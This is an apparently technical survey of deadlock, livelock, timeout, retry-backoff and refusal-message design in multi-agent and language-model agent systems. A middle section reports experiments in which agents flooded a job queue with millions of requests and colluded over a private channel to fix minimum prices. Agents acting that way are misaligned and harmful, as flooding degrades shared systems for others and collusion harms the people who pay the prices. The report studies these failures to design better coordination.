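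In the repaired protocol, the developer locks only the repository and releases it after merging, and the CI runner locks only the build server and releases it after finishing its work. Neither agent now holds one lock while waiting for the other, so they cannot form a circular wait. The repair also removed the build-server step from the developer's prompt. A fixed lock order would also have prevented the circular wait, but each agent would still have held two resources at once.

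The same protocol had a fault that did not involve a ring. The reviewer stopped after three approvals, so a developer who needed another review after a failed build would wait for an agent that had already finished. After the repair, the reviewer continues until every developer has reported being done.

*TraceFix* tested both versions of this protocol in nine runs each, using GPT-5 mini agents. Without faults, both met every objective. The original met 79.2% of its objectives with one injected fault per run and 70.8% with two, while the repaired version still met them all. No run ended in deadlock, so the gain cannot have come from breaking the circular wait. The repaired reviewer and clearer retry instructions are more likely causes.

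In the full 48-task benchmark, 30 protocols passed the checker on the first attempt, and the others needed at most four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 failed checks. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately, because language models reliably reproduce the familiar rule of taking locks in alphabetical order. The difficult cases combined messages with retries. For example, one agent would finish its list of expected messages and stop, and then another would resend a request after a failure.

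Across 15 tasks and 270 runs, 31.1% of runs with unrepaired protocols ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of runs with repaired ones. Runs with repaired protocols can still stall because the checker verifies only the written protocol, and agents, which read their steps in a prompt, can skip or reorder them. The checker also does not look for livelock or starvation, and its search covers only a limited number of messages per channel, three by default.

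Another experiment compared four ways of running the agents, with 432 runs of GPT-5 mini for each.

| How the agents coordinate | Deadlock or livelock | Runs that met every objective |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, plus a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt, without this monitor | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| A central program handles all messages and locks | 4.5% | 44.7% |
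| Free conversation, with no locks | 32.6% | 29.3% |

The central program had the fewest stalls but met every objective in under half of its runs, because it could not adapt when one of the agents' tools failed unexpectedly. Preventing stalls is not enough to make agents finish their work. Similarly, Mistral's groups in the dining philosophers test often avoided deadlock but never ate.

### Finding a ring while the services run

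Detecting a circular wait is easy if one program can track every wait. *SyncPlan* (2026) coordinates language-model agents in a simulated environment, and its planner can tell an agent to wait until another reaches a certain point. At every simulation step, the system builds the wait-for graph and checks it for cycles. If it finds one, the planner makes a new plan.

No such central program exists when different teams run the services. Rowicki and colleagues instead place a small monitor beside each service. All the service's messages pass through its monitor, which needs no access to the service's code. Monitors also send each other probes with unique identifiers.

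Each monitor keeps a list of callers that its service hasn't answered yet. When the service sends a request, the monitor creates a new probe, which it discards when the reply arrives. If another caller sends a request while the service is waiting, the monitor sends its current probe to that caller's monitor. When a monitor receives another monitor's probe, it passes the probe on to the monitors of every caller on its list if its own service is waiting, and otherwise ignores it. If a monitor receives its own current probe, it reports a deadlock.

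Here is what happens when the order, pricing and discount services from the earlier example form a ring.

| Event | What the monitors do |
|---|---|
| Order asks pricing | Order's monitor creates probe P. Pricing's monitor lists order as a caller. |
| Pricing asks discount | Pricing's monitor creates probe Q. Discount's monitor lists pricing. |
| Discount asks order | Discount's monitor creates probe R. Order's monitor lists discount and sends it P, because order is already waiting. |
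| P reaches discount | Discount is waiting and P is not its probe, so its monitor forwards P to pricing. |
| P reaches pricing | Pricing is waiting too, so its monitor forwards P to order. |
| P reaches order | Order's monitor recognizes P and raises the alarm. |

The checkout page is waiting for the order service but raises no alarm. Nothing is waiting for the page, so there is nowhere to send its probe. Only services in the ring raise alarms. Each probe carries a list of the services that forwarded it, so the report names the whole ring.

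The probes travel backwards through the wait-for graph, from each service to its callers. Rowicki and colleagues first tried sending them forwards, as Chandy, Misra and Haas had proposed for resources, but found that this can raise false alarms. Suppose A is waiting for B, and B is waiting for C. B's monitor sends a probe to C. C then answers B, but before the answer arrives, C sends A a request. C's monitor now forwards the old probe to A, and A's monitor forwards it to B. Because the probe has returned to its owner, B's monitor reports a deadlock, although C's answer is about to arrive. When probes move backwards, a monitor sends them only to callers that its service has not answered, so a probe cannot follow a wait that has already ended.

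Rowicki and colleagues proved that their monitors raise no false alarms. They also proved that an alarm remains possible after any deadlock, and that the monitors will eventually raise one if each keeps getting a chance to run. They verified the proofs with the proof checker Coq, except for the last step, which covers the assumption that every monitor keeps getting a chance to run.

The proofs assume that a service handles one request at a time and waits until it gets a reply, so they don't cover a caller that gives up. A monitor observes only messages and therefore can't detect when a caller silently stops waiting.

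The researchers measured the overhead in randomly generated systems of 16 to 11,000 services. About 30% of the systems deadlocked. Passing every message through monitors tripled the number of messages, although most of the extra ones add little overhead when a monitor and its service share a machine. Probes add further traffic, so the researchers had each monitor wait before sending its first probe and cancel the probe if a reply came in the meantime. With a long enough delay, the increase in messages between services was barely noticeable.

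Delaying the probe also delays the alarm. In one run with a five-second delay, the services deadlocked after about three seconds, and the alarm came at about eight. The delay works like a timeout, but setting it too short causes only an unnecessary probe, whereas too short a timeout cancels a request that would have succeeded. Rowicki and colleagues tested the delayed version but did not prove it correct. Their monitors only report a deadlock, so an operator or another program still has to break it.

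### Choosing a time limit

A timeout needs no list of callers and no graph. It frees an agent from a ring of any shape, as long as the agent releases what it holds. However, it also cuts off slow replies.

The time limit on waiting for another agent should reflect how long that agent needs to produce an answer, which is usually far longer than the network takes to deliver it. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a travel-booking test with agents from three organizations, in which the language model took about 35 seconds in a typical run and sending and receiving the messages took about 0.2 seconds.

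Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests that will succeed if it waits long enough. Half of the replies arrive within 10 seconds, 90% within 30, 95% within a minute, 99% within two minutes, 99.9% within five, and the last within ten. Another five requests are stuck in a circular wait and will never get a reply. These figures are made up, but in many systems most replies are similarly quick and a few are very slow.

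| Time limit | Good requests cancelled | Delay before each stuck request ends | Total time spent on requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 | 10 seconds | 5,050 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 30 seconds | 3,150 seconds |
| 1 minute | 50 | 1 minute | 3,300 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 2 minutes | 1,800 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 5 minutes | 1,800 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 10 minutes | 3,000 seconds |

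With a 30-second limit, 105 requests time out, but only five are stuck, so about 95% of the timeouts are false alarms. With a five-minute limit, only one in six timeouts is a false alarm, but each stuck agent waits five minutes, and anyone who needs a resource it holds has to wait too.

The best limit depends on how common stalls are. With five stuck requests, limits of two and five minutes waste the least time. With 50, the 30-second limit would waste 4,500 seconds and the five-minute limit 15,300. Reply times alone are therefore not enough to choose a limit. It also helps to know how often agents get stuck and what else stops while they wait.

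Retrying a cancelled request helps if the delay was temporary, but not if the task itself takes longer than the time limit. A review that takes 40 seconds will fail at a 30-second limit every time. Raising the limit with each attempt lets the review finish, and capping the number of attempts stops the agent from retrying forever.

### One deadline for both sides

A timeout can also waste the receiver's work if the two sides count from different moments. Suppose agent A asks agent B for a review at 12:00:00 and will wait one minute, but a network fault delays the request until 12:00:50. If B also allows a minute, starting when the request arrives, it may work until 12:01:50, 50 seconds after A has given up.

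The Agent Transfer Protocol, which Qiu and colleagues designed for messages between different organizations' agents, avoids this by attaching the time limit to the request. The deadline is the time A created the request plus A's limit, or plus 300 seconds, the protocol's normal delivery window, if A sets no limit. Every server on the route calculates the same deadline, which is 12:01:00 in this example. A server that receives the request after the deadline returns an error code for a missed deadline, and a request still in a queue at the deadline expires.

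The deadline is the same for everyone only if their clocks agree. The protocol accepts messages with a creation time up to 60 seconds in the future, so two servers' clocks could differ by nearly a minute without causing an error. These rules apply to the servers, so if B has already collected the request, it could keep working past the deadline unless its own software also checks the time.

Servers retry failed deliveries within the same window. The first retry comes after one second, and the interval then doubles. If the receiving server refuses every connection, the last attempt comes after about 255 seconds. When Qiu and colleagues blocked a receiving server for 240 seconds, every message eventually arrived. When they blocked it for 270 seconds, three or four messages expired in each run, all sent in about the first 15 seconds of the outage. For an ordinary message, the sending agent learns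 of such a failure only if it asked for an acknowledgement.

### Checking for a ring before each wait

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) combines a check for circular waits with a time limit. The system divides a job into tasks for several language-model agents and records which tasks need the results of others. Agents normally send messages without stopping for an answer. If an agent needs an answer before it can make a decision, the system records the original question, the agent that should answer, how long to wait, and the information the waiting agent will need to continue. Only a reply linked to that question ends the wait, not an acknowledgement that the message was seen.

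Before an agent starts waiting for another, the system checks that the other agent can answer without the waiting agent's task being finished first. Suppose an agent writing a data loader wants to see test results before it submits its work, so it asks the testing agent and prepares to wait. The testing agent cannot start until a supervisor has accepted the data loader, so each agent would be waiting for the other. The check prevents this deadlock, and nobody needs to detect it later or wait for a timeout.

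The check finds only dependencies that the system has recorded. If the testing agent is also waiting for a file lock that AutoSwarm doesn't manage, a ring of waits could still form through that lock. The system must also finish checking and recording one wait before it checks the next. Otherwise, it could approve both A's wait for B and B's wait for A, because neither would be on record when the other was checked.

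The time limit handles cases that the check misses. When a wait expires, the system can pass the unanswered question, along with the evidence gathered so far, to the supervisor of the agent that asked it. The supervisor can clarify the question, give the work to another agent, or remove a dependency no longer needed. The system does not treat the missing result as accepted, so tasks that depend on it remain blocked. Other tasks continue, including any that the waiting agent can do without the answer.

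AutoSwarm solved 74.36% of the planning problems in a Minecraft crafting simulator, compared with 60.68% for a single agent using the same model. Removing either the supervisors' reviews or the detailed task specifications lowered AutoSwarm's score. Li and colleagues did not test a version without the check for circular waits, so the results don't show how often that check prevents a deadlock.

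## Agents that flood a job queue with repeated requests

An agent that cannot get what it needs may keep asking instead of waiting. Anthropic's post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that asked the system to take a job 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

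Fifty programs polling at that rate would send 2.4 million requests in about 27 minutes. Anthropic gives figures only for this run, which is an example of how bad a flood can get, so we can't use them to estimate how often floods happen.

### Why every agent polls so fast

Suppose 50 agents want places in a queue, and each place goes to the first agent to ask after it comes free. If every agent asks once a second, each gets about 2% of the places. An agent that speeds up to 30 requests a second sends 30 of every 79 requests, so it gets about 38%. Every other agent has the same reason to speed up. Once they all do, each gets 2% again, and the queue has to answer 1,500 requests a second instead of 50. If one agent then returned to one request a second while the others didn't, it would get less than 0.1% of the places.

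*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success. Refusals also use bandwidth, so a flood of requests can leave less for accepting jobs.

In a crowd of people, some would probably poll slowly and others would give up. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, as they did with the forks, which is why Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance". When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) makes the related point that agents built from the same model may all interpret a shared message the same way, and "queue full" is a shared message.

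*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested language-model agents on a problem in which each agent decides whether to use a resource that can't serve them all. The agents coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents because they will have different histories and developers. But it also expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

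Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practices and protocols, but cautions that its success depends on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Its other experiments also give reason for doubt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents could talk to each other and still all defected at the same time. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round. Agents could also break a polling rate agreed on the forum, and the first to do so would collect the 38%. It is safer for the queue to enforce a limit by ignoring requests that come too early.

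### Formulas for the cooldown

The table gives the common rules for how long an agent waits after its nth refusal in a row. The examples use a base of one second and a cap of 64 seconds.

| Rule | Wait after the nth refusal | Example waits, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cooldown | c | 64, 64, 64 |
| Capped doubling | min(cap, base × 2^(n−1)) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 64 |
| Doubling plus a small random part | min(cap, base × 2^(n−1) + random(0, base)) | 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, and so on to 32–33, then 64, 64 |
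| Random over the whole range | random(0, min(cap, base × 2^(n−1))) | 0–1, 0–2, 0–4, and so on to 0–64 |
| Penalty score | base × 2^s, where refusals raise s and time or success lowers it | depends on the agent's history |

A fixed cooldown is the simplest rule. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a program between coding agents and the company that serves their model. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, the program refuses all new ones for ten seconds, then lets a single test request through. If the test succeeds, the program resumes normal service. Otherwise, it restarts the ten-second cooldown.

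A fixed wait between requests doesn't adjust to the number of agents making them. *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems*, an article from the University of Notre Dame, compares ways for many clients to submit batch jobs to a queue. When clients retried after a fixed wait, the number of jobs getting through fell to zero after about 400 clients. With a retry rule modelled on Ethernet, the number stayed high, though lower than under light load.

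Ethernet links computers, originally through one shared cable. If two computers transmitted at once, both messages were lost. In the 1976 design, each computer then waited for a random time and tried again, doubling the average wait after every further collision. A computer therefore slowed down when the cable was busy, without knowing how many others were using it.

Doubling the wait soon makes it very long, so programmers cap it. The Amazon article points out that all the clients then keep retrying at the capped rate, so Amazon usually limits the number of tries as well.

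Unless each wait includes a random delay, agents refused at the same moment calculate the same wait and retry together. According to Vercel, tasks restarted without random delays during Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, and all of them hit one database table. Recovery took about 2 hours 40 minutes in one region and roughly 40 minutes elsewhere.

Most programmers seem not to randomize retry delays. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry settings in production code. Only one randomized its delay, and 35 retried with no delay. About a third of the projects where their search found no retry code did contain some, so the sample is incomplete.

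The third rule in the table, from *HiveMind*, stops adding randomness at the cap. Once the doubled wait reaches 64 seconds, the formula always returns exactly 64, so agents that reach the cap together can keep retrying at the same time. Full jitter, which draws the wait at random between zero and the capped wait, avoids this. Its average wait at the cap is 32 seconds instead of 64, so agents there send twice as many requests unless the cap is doubled.

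For scheduled jobs, Amazon has each machine calculate a delay that looks random but is the same every time, so that an overload repeats in a pattern engineers can recognize. Agents could do the same, provided that each calculates its delay from its own number and not a shared one such as the job's.

### A penalty score that remembers

Ordinary backoff usually resets to the shortest wait after a success, so in a crowded queue, an agent that finally gets a job accepted would go straight back to asking every second. A penalty score falls gradually instead.

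Mehan and Saluja use such a score to decide whether a program may retry at all. After each request, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the request failed. Four failures in a row raise the score from zero to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and then 0.34. When the score is above 0.3, the program halves its retry budget every second, and the budget recovers only after the score drops below 0.05.

This score changes only when a request finishes. That works for a service with a steady flow of new requests, but an agent that stops sending requests would keep its bad score indefinitely. A score for polling agents should also decay with time.

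In this example with made-up numbers, each refusal adds 1 to an agent's score, up to a maximum of 6. The score halves with each accepted job and after every ten minutes. The cooldown is 2^s seconds, where s is the score. An agent refused many times in a row has a score of 6 and waits 64 seconds. When one of its jobs is accepted, its score falls to 3 and its next cooldown is 8 seconds, rather than the 1 second it would be if the score reset to 0. If the agent does nothing for 20 minutes, a score of 6 falls to 1.5.

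The score has to decay slowly compared with the longest cooldown. If it halved every 64 seconds, it would fall so much during each wait that the cooldown would settle at about 23 seconds and never reach the cap, however often the queue refused.

### What a long cooldown costs

Fifty agents that each poll 30 times a second send 1,500 requests a second. With a 64-second cooldown, they send 0.78 a second, about 1,900 times fewer. But if a place comes free at a random moment, each agent then takes an average of 32 seconds, half the cooldown, to detect it.

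The place may not stay empty that long, because another agent may ask sooner. That depends on whether the agents ask at different times.

| What a refused agent does | Requests per second from 50 agents | Average delay before a given agent notices a free place | Average delay before any agent notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 30 times a second | 1,500 | 0.02 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Waits 64 seconds, in step with the others | 0.78 | 32 seconds | 32 seconds |
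| Waits 64 seconds, from a random starting time | 0.78 | 32 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Waits a random time up to 64 seconds | 1.56 | 21 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Waits for the queue to call it | 0 | Until its turn comes | The time one message takes |

When the agents are synchronized, an open slot in the queue stays empty for half a minute, and then 50 requests arrive at once and 49 fail. If the agents start at random times, the slot stays empty for little more than a second. Which agent gets it still depends on luck, because the slot goes to the next one to ask, not the one that has waited longest.

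A queue that notifies the next agent removes most of this load. Agyemang and colleagues' program does this by counting the requests in progress, holding any above the limit, and waking one held request whenever another finishes. Fifty agents would each send one request and nothing more until notified. If the queue notifies them in order of arrival, no agent waits indefinitely.

The queue now has to store a list of waiting agents, and it depends on the agent it notifies to respond. If that agent has crashed or the message is lost, the slot can stay empty while 49 other agents wait. An offer should therefore expire, like a lease, after which the queue notifies the next agent. Agents can also poll every few minutes in case a notification was lost, which adds little load when polling is only a backup.

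### When retries keep an overload going

Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps in a long overload only if it reduces the total work. If a million customers each visit a website once a day, making them wait before retrying only delays the work. But if a small fleet of workers polls a queue and each finishes one request before sending the next, longer waits mean fewer requests.

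The 50 agents are comparable to the fleet of workers only if each runs a single polling program. If an agent starts a new program for every job while its old ones are still polling, it adds clients faster than backoff can slow them down. The cooldown should therefore apply to the agent as a whole.

A retry storm is an overload that retries prolong after its original cause has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) studies a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. If a brief fault left a backlog of 100 requests, the server could use its spare half a request a second to clear it in 200 seconds, as long as nobody retried. If clients resend more than one request in 19, the retries use up the spare capacity and the backlog never shrinks. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a collection of 22 failures, from 11 organizations,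 that outlasted their cause, more than half of them sustained by retries.

*RetryGuard* (2025) found that under sustained overload, doubling and randomizing the delays between retries only spread the useless retries over time. A fixed retry budget reduced their number but did not eliminate them. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services in which 60% of requests to the last three failed. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With up to three retries at doubling, randomized delays, only 41.5% did, because the retries took queue places from new requests. With their adaptive retry budget, 54.9% succeeded, about the same as without retries.

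Retries at several layers multiply. The Amazon article describes a chain of five services that each try three times, so one customer's call can become 243 requests to the database at the end. Amazon usually retries at only one point in the chain. An agent's requests can pass through similar layers, since the model, the tool it uses and the network library underneath may each retry. With three tries at each layer, one intended request could become 27.

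*HiveMind*, by contrast, seems to show that retries can help. Agyemang and colleagues simulated coding agents sharing a model service that accepted 50 requests a minute. With 50 agents, all of them failed when they called the service directly, and none failed when a program between them and the service managed their requests. In a separate test with 11 agents, 81.8% of the agents still failed when the program limited how many requests ran at once, and automatic retries were the most important single feature.

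This kind of failure is different because the limit of 50 requests a minute renews itself. A request that fails now can succeed shortly afterwards. A single program that knew the limit also made all the retries, so it could space them out. The comparison was with simulated agents that did not retry at all and stopped for good at the first error they could not recover from. The managed runs also took longer, because requests had to wait until the limit allowed them.

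### How many tries are enough

An agent also needs a retry limit, a number of attempts after which it gives up. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) examines how this limit affects agents that edit shared documents. Its system uses optimistic concurrency control, the scheme that replaced Cursor's locks, so an agent whose edit fails must read the new version and try again, up to five times by default.

If each try fails independently with probability c, the conflict rate, an agent succeeds within K tries with probability 1 − c^K. Khan measured a conflict rate of 0.856 with 16 agents editing the same document, which gives about a 54% chance of success within five tries. The paper uses the same formula but prints 47%. An agent needs 20 tries for at least a 95% chance of success. The paper prints 19, which gives 94.8%.

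Khan repeated the measurement with up to 64 agents. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Agents | Conflict rate | Chance of success within 5 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.676 | 86% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.790 | 69% | 13 |
| 16 | 0.869 | 50% | 22 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 50% | 22 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 77% | 11 |

Khan's own table has the same values in the first three rows but gives 28 tries for 32 agents and 12 for 64. Khan suggests that the conflict rate fell with 64 agents because the server processed edits one at a time, so many agents had to queue. Queuing spaced out their edits, much as a cooldown would.

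The formula overestimates the chance of success when failures come in bursts. Suppose that a document is busy 80% of the time, when every try fails, and quiet for the other 20%, when 28% of tries fail. The average conflict rate is still 0.856. But an agent that makes all five tries within one period can succeed only if that period is quiet, when it almost always does. Its overall chance is therefore about 20%, compared with the 54% that the formula gives. Agents that all start rewriting after the same rejection are likely to produce such bursts, because they finish at about the same time and collide again. Khan recommends at least twice as many tries when conflicts are correlated. Spacing the tries out also helps, since a later one may fall in a quiet period.

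A retry limit alone would not work in the run with 2.4 million requests. By the formula, an agent would need about 61,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting one job accepted, which would take 34 minutes at 30 requests a second. With a limit of five, nearly every agent would give up. But the conflict rate is this high mostly because of the polling itself. With a cooldown, far fewer requests would compete for the same number of places, and a small limit could be reasonable.

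Retrying until every request is accepted is not always worthwhile. For several agents writing one document together, Khan compared retrying each edit until it was accepted with letting later edits overwrite earlier ones. A language model judged that the final documents contradicted themselves in 100% of runs with retries and 85.6% of runs with overwriting, because the retries preserved the agents' conflicting contributions.

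### Sending a penalty back along a loop

A penalty can also teach an agent to send its requests to a different agent. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dutta, Jennings and Moreau, 2005) simulates a wireless telephone network in which every relay station is an agent. To connect a call, an agent reserves one unit of its own bandwidth and passes the request to a neighbour, which does the same until the request reaches its destination. For each destination, an agent keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much free bandwidth it will find through each neighbour. It usually picks a neighbour with a high estimate.

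These estimates can be wrong, and a request can then return to an agent that has already handled it. The call now holds bandwidth around a loop that brings it no closer to its destination. Each request carries a list of the agents it has passed through, so an agent detects the loop when it finds its own name there. That agent sends a penalty message backwards around the loop. Each agent on the loop lowers its estimate for the neighbour it chose, releases the bandwidth it had reserved for the detour, and passes a smaller penalty to the agent before it.

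The penalty is −0.9^(x+1), where x is the number of steps back from the agent that closed the loop (x = 0 for that agent). The updated estimate is (1 − α) × old estimate + α × penalty, where α sets how fast agents learn.

Suppose a request travels from A to B to C to D, and D sends it back to B. B, C and D each had an estimate of 0.6 for the neighbour they chose, and α is 0.1.

| Agent | Neighbour it chose | Penalty | New estimate |
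|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | −0.9 | 0.450 |
| C | D | −0.81 | 0.459 |
| B | C | −0.729 | 0.467 |

D gets the largest penalty because Dutta and colleagues assume that agents further from the end of the loop are less responsible for it. A gets none, since it is not on the loop.

The new estimates change which neighbours agents are likely to choose next, but don't forbid any choice. Each agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(estimate/τ), so a smaller τ makes it favour the highest estimate more strongly. If D has one other neighbour with an estimate of 0.5 and τ is 0.1, its chance of choosing B again falls from 73% to 38%. Dutta and colleagues report that the penalties substantially reduced the number and size of loops in their experiments, but give no figures.

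A penalized route can recover when a call connects, because the agents along its path send back how much bandwidth they actually have free and each agent updates its estimates. The penalty therefore fades through successful calls rather than over time. An agent that never tried B again would never learn that the route had improved, which is one reason to choose routes partly at random.

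## Refusal messages in negotiation and task-sharing protocols

An explicit refusal, unlike silence, shows a requester that its message arrived and that the other agent is still running. Task-sharing protocols have included refusals for more than forty years, but they differ in how much information a refusal contains and what the requester can do with it.

### Calls for bids

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) describes how computers can share work by bidding for it. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces the task, the requirements for bidders and a deadline for bids. Computers that can do the work send bids, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder.

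If no bid arrives before the expiry time, the manager can't tell whether no computer meets the requirements or whether those that do are busy or have ranked other tasks higher. Smith therefore let the manager ask for an immediate response, and the possible answers included busy, ineligible and uninterested. If the others are busy, the manager can announce the task again soon. If they are ineligible, it has to relax the requirements or leave the task undone.

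Refusals also save time when some agents do bid. Suppose a manager sends five agents a call that expires after 60 seconds, and within four seconds two of them bid and three refuse. The manager can award the task at second 4. If the three unwilling agents stay silent instead, the manager has to wait until second 60, because any of them might still send a better bid.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later published message protocols based on these ideas. In its request protocol, the receiver either refuses, with a reason, or agrees and later reports success or failure. A refusal means that the receiver has not carried out the action, so the requester can safely give the job to another agent. If the receiver doesn't reply, the requester can't be sure of this, as the repeated jobs in Waldo and colleagues' example showed. A failure report is less clear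 than a refusal because the receiver may have done part of the work.

FIPA also adapted the Contract Net. An agent answers a call for proposals with a proposal or a refusal, and the manager rejects any proposal that arrives after the deadline. The manager also sends rejections to the losing bidders, which Smith's version did not. Without a rejection, an agent that set aside an hour on its graphics processor when it bid must either keep the hour free or risk winning a task it can no longer do. Bids that expire would also solve this problem.

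*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) uses the Contract Net pattern for personal assistants that negotiate for their users. One agent sends a call for offers with a deadline, the others send offers, and the caller accepts or rejects them. Receivers acknowledge messages, and a sender that gets no acknowledgement in time resends the message after increasingly long delays. An acknowledgement shows that the message arrived, but the sender still has to wait for the answer.

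Under the strictest of the exchange's three policies for choosing an offer, the caller waits for every offer before deciding, so one silent agent can delay the decision until the deadline. In two-minute tests of this policy with 5, 9 and 12 bidders, the bidders sent a total of 78 offers. The logs contain no acceptances or rejections, so the bidders never learned whether they had won, but the paper counts the rounds as completed.

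Lorenzoni and colleagues also ran the exchange for 12 hours without a significant rise in delays. The bidders were simple scripts that answered within milliseconds, so the run is evidence that the exchange delivers messages reliably. It doesn't show whether language models would answer in time, or what a caller would do if they didn't.

### The states of an Agent2Agent task

Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025, is a protocol for delegating work to agents that other teams or companies run. The requester sees only a task number and the task's state, not how the other agent works. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list it for a release on 2 November. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes nine task states. The table gives the next step that each state suggests, except for "unspecified", which carries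 no information.

| State | What it means | What the requester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has received the task | Wait, or check again later |
| Working | The agent has started | Wait, or check again later |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Supply it on the same task |
| Authorization required | The agent needs credentials | Supply them |
| Completed | The task succeeded | Use the result |
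| Rejected | The agent declined the task | Ask another agent or change the request |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | Find out what was done, then perhaps retry |
| Canceled | Somebody stopped the task | Start a new task if the work is still needed |

Only the "submitted" and "working" states leave the requester waiting for the other agent. Neither state has a built-in time limit, so the requester still needs to set its own.

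By default, a requester's call doesn't return until the task has ended or the other agent needs something. Ghumare notes that this suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute research job, and suspects that it explains many complaints about timeouts. A requester can instead ask for the call to return at once, then check the task's state, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address for notifications.

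The default also affects circular waits. Suppose agent A sends agent B a task, and B then finds that it needs a file from A. If B sets the task to "input required", A's call returns and A can send the file. B might instead send A a new task. If A doesn't read that task until its first call returns, the two agents are stuck in the same way as the order, pricing and discount services.

The A2A protocol has no task state that means "not now". A busy agent can reject the task and explain why in a message, but software that reads only the state can't distinguish a temporary refusal from a permanent one. Rejection is also final. Sending another message about the same task produces an error, so the requester has to open a new task to ask again. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, messages have an optional field for the IDs of related tasks, so the new request can refer to the old one.

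Some services report refusals as failures. The health-care AI company Corti offers its agents through two versions of the protocol's interface, one of which shows both "rejected" and "authorization required" as "failed", with an explanation in the text. Corti's agents reject a task when, for example, the customer has run out of credits. A program that retries every failed task would therefore keep sending a request that cannot succeed, while a program that never retries would abandon a task that needed only authorization.

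### Never, not now, and waiting for you

A refusal can mean that the answer will always be no, that it is no for now, or that the refusing agent is itself waiting for the requester. For example, agent A may hold the test server and ask agent B for the database, and B may refuse because it is waiting for the test server.

If B answers "never", for example because A has no permission to read the data, A should stop asking B. It can ask for a different database or fall back on a local copy. Asking again makes sense only if something relevant has changed, such as A's permissions. A written reason for the refusal also gives a language-model agent new text to act on.

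If B answers "in use until second 12", A should ask again at second 12. If B gives the same time to many agents, each should add a random delay, or B should give each agent a different time. B's estimate may also be wrong, so A still needs a limit on how often it asks again.

If B answers "I am waiting for the test server, which you hold", A has to release the server, because waiting or asking again won't help. B then runs its five-second tests and finishes at second 5, and A takes both resources and finishes at second 10. With staggered timeouts, they needed 20 seconds.

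If agents A and B send each other requests at the same moment, each can truthfully refuse because it is waiting for the other. If both then release what they hold and start again, they are in a livelock, which repeats faster than it would if they had to wait for a timeout. They need a rule that makes exactly one of them give way.

### Letting the older agent wait

*System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 1978) introduced the "wait-die" rule for databases. Each transaction, a group of database operations that must succeed or fail together, gets a number when it starts, usually the time. If a transaction asks for a lock that a younger one holds, it may wait. If an older one holds the lock, the requester gets a refusal and "dies", which means it undoes its work, releases its locks, and tries again later with its original start time.

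Suppose agent A started at second 0 and agent B at second 1, and at second 2 each asks for what the other holds. A is older, so it waits for the database. B is younger, so it is refused and releases the database. A runs its tests and finishes at second 7, and B can then take both resources and finish at second 12. B can be refused without detecting the cycle of waiting agents, because the refusal depends only on the two start times.

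The proof that this rule prevents circular waits resembles the one for a fixed lock order. An agent waits only for agents that started later than it did, so every arrow in the wait-for graph points to an agent with a later start time. A cycle would therefore require an agent to have started later than itself, which is impossible.

The proof requires that no two agents have the same start time, so systems usually add a machine number to break ties. The rule must still hold when a lock passes to a new holder. If several agents are waiting, the lock should go to the youngest, because all the others are then older than the new holder and may keep waiting. Each new holder is older than the last, and only finitely many agents are older still, so the oldest agent eventually gets the lock.

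Keeping each agent's original start time prevents starvation. The oldest agent is never refused, since every lock it wants is either free or held by a younger agent. It may have to wait, but without a ring of waiting agents, each wait ends as long as every agent that can run eventually finishes or releases its locks. Once the oldest agent finishes, the next oldest takes its place. Only a finite number of agents started before any given one, so each eventually becomes the oldest.

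An agent that took a new start time at every attempt could be refused forever. Suppose an agent starts at second 3 and asks for a lock held by an agent that started at second 0. It gets a refusal and tries again at second 10, when the holder is an agent that started at second 5. If it kept its original start time, it is the older of the two and may wait. If it took a new start time of 10, it is the younger and gets another refusal. At second 20 it may find a holder that started at second 15, and so on.

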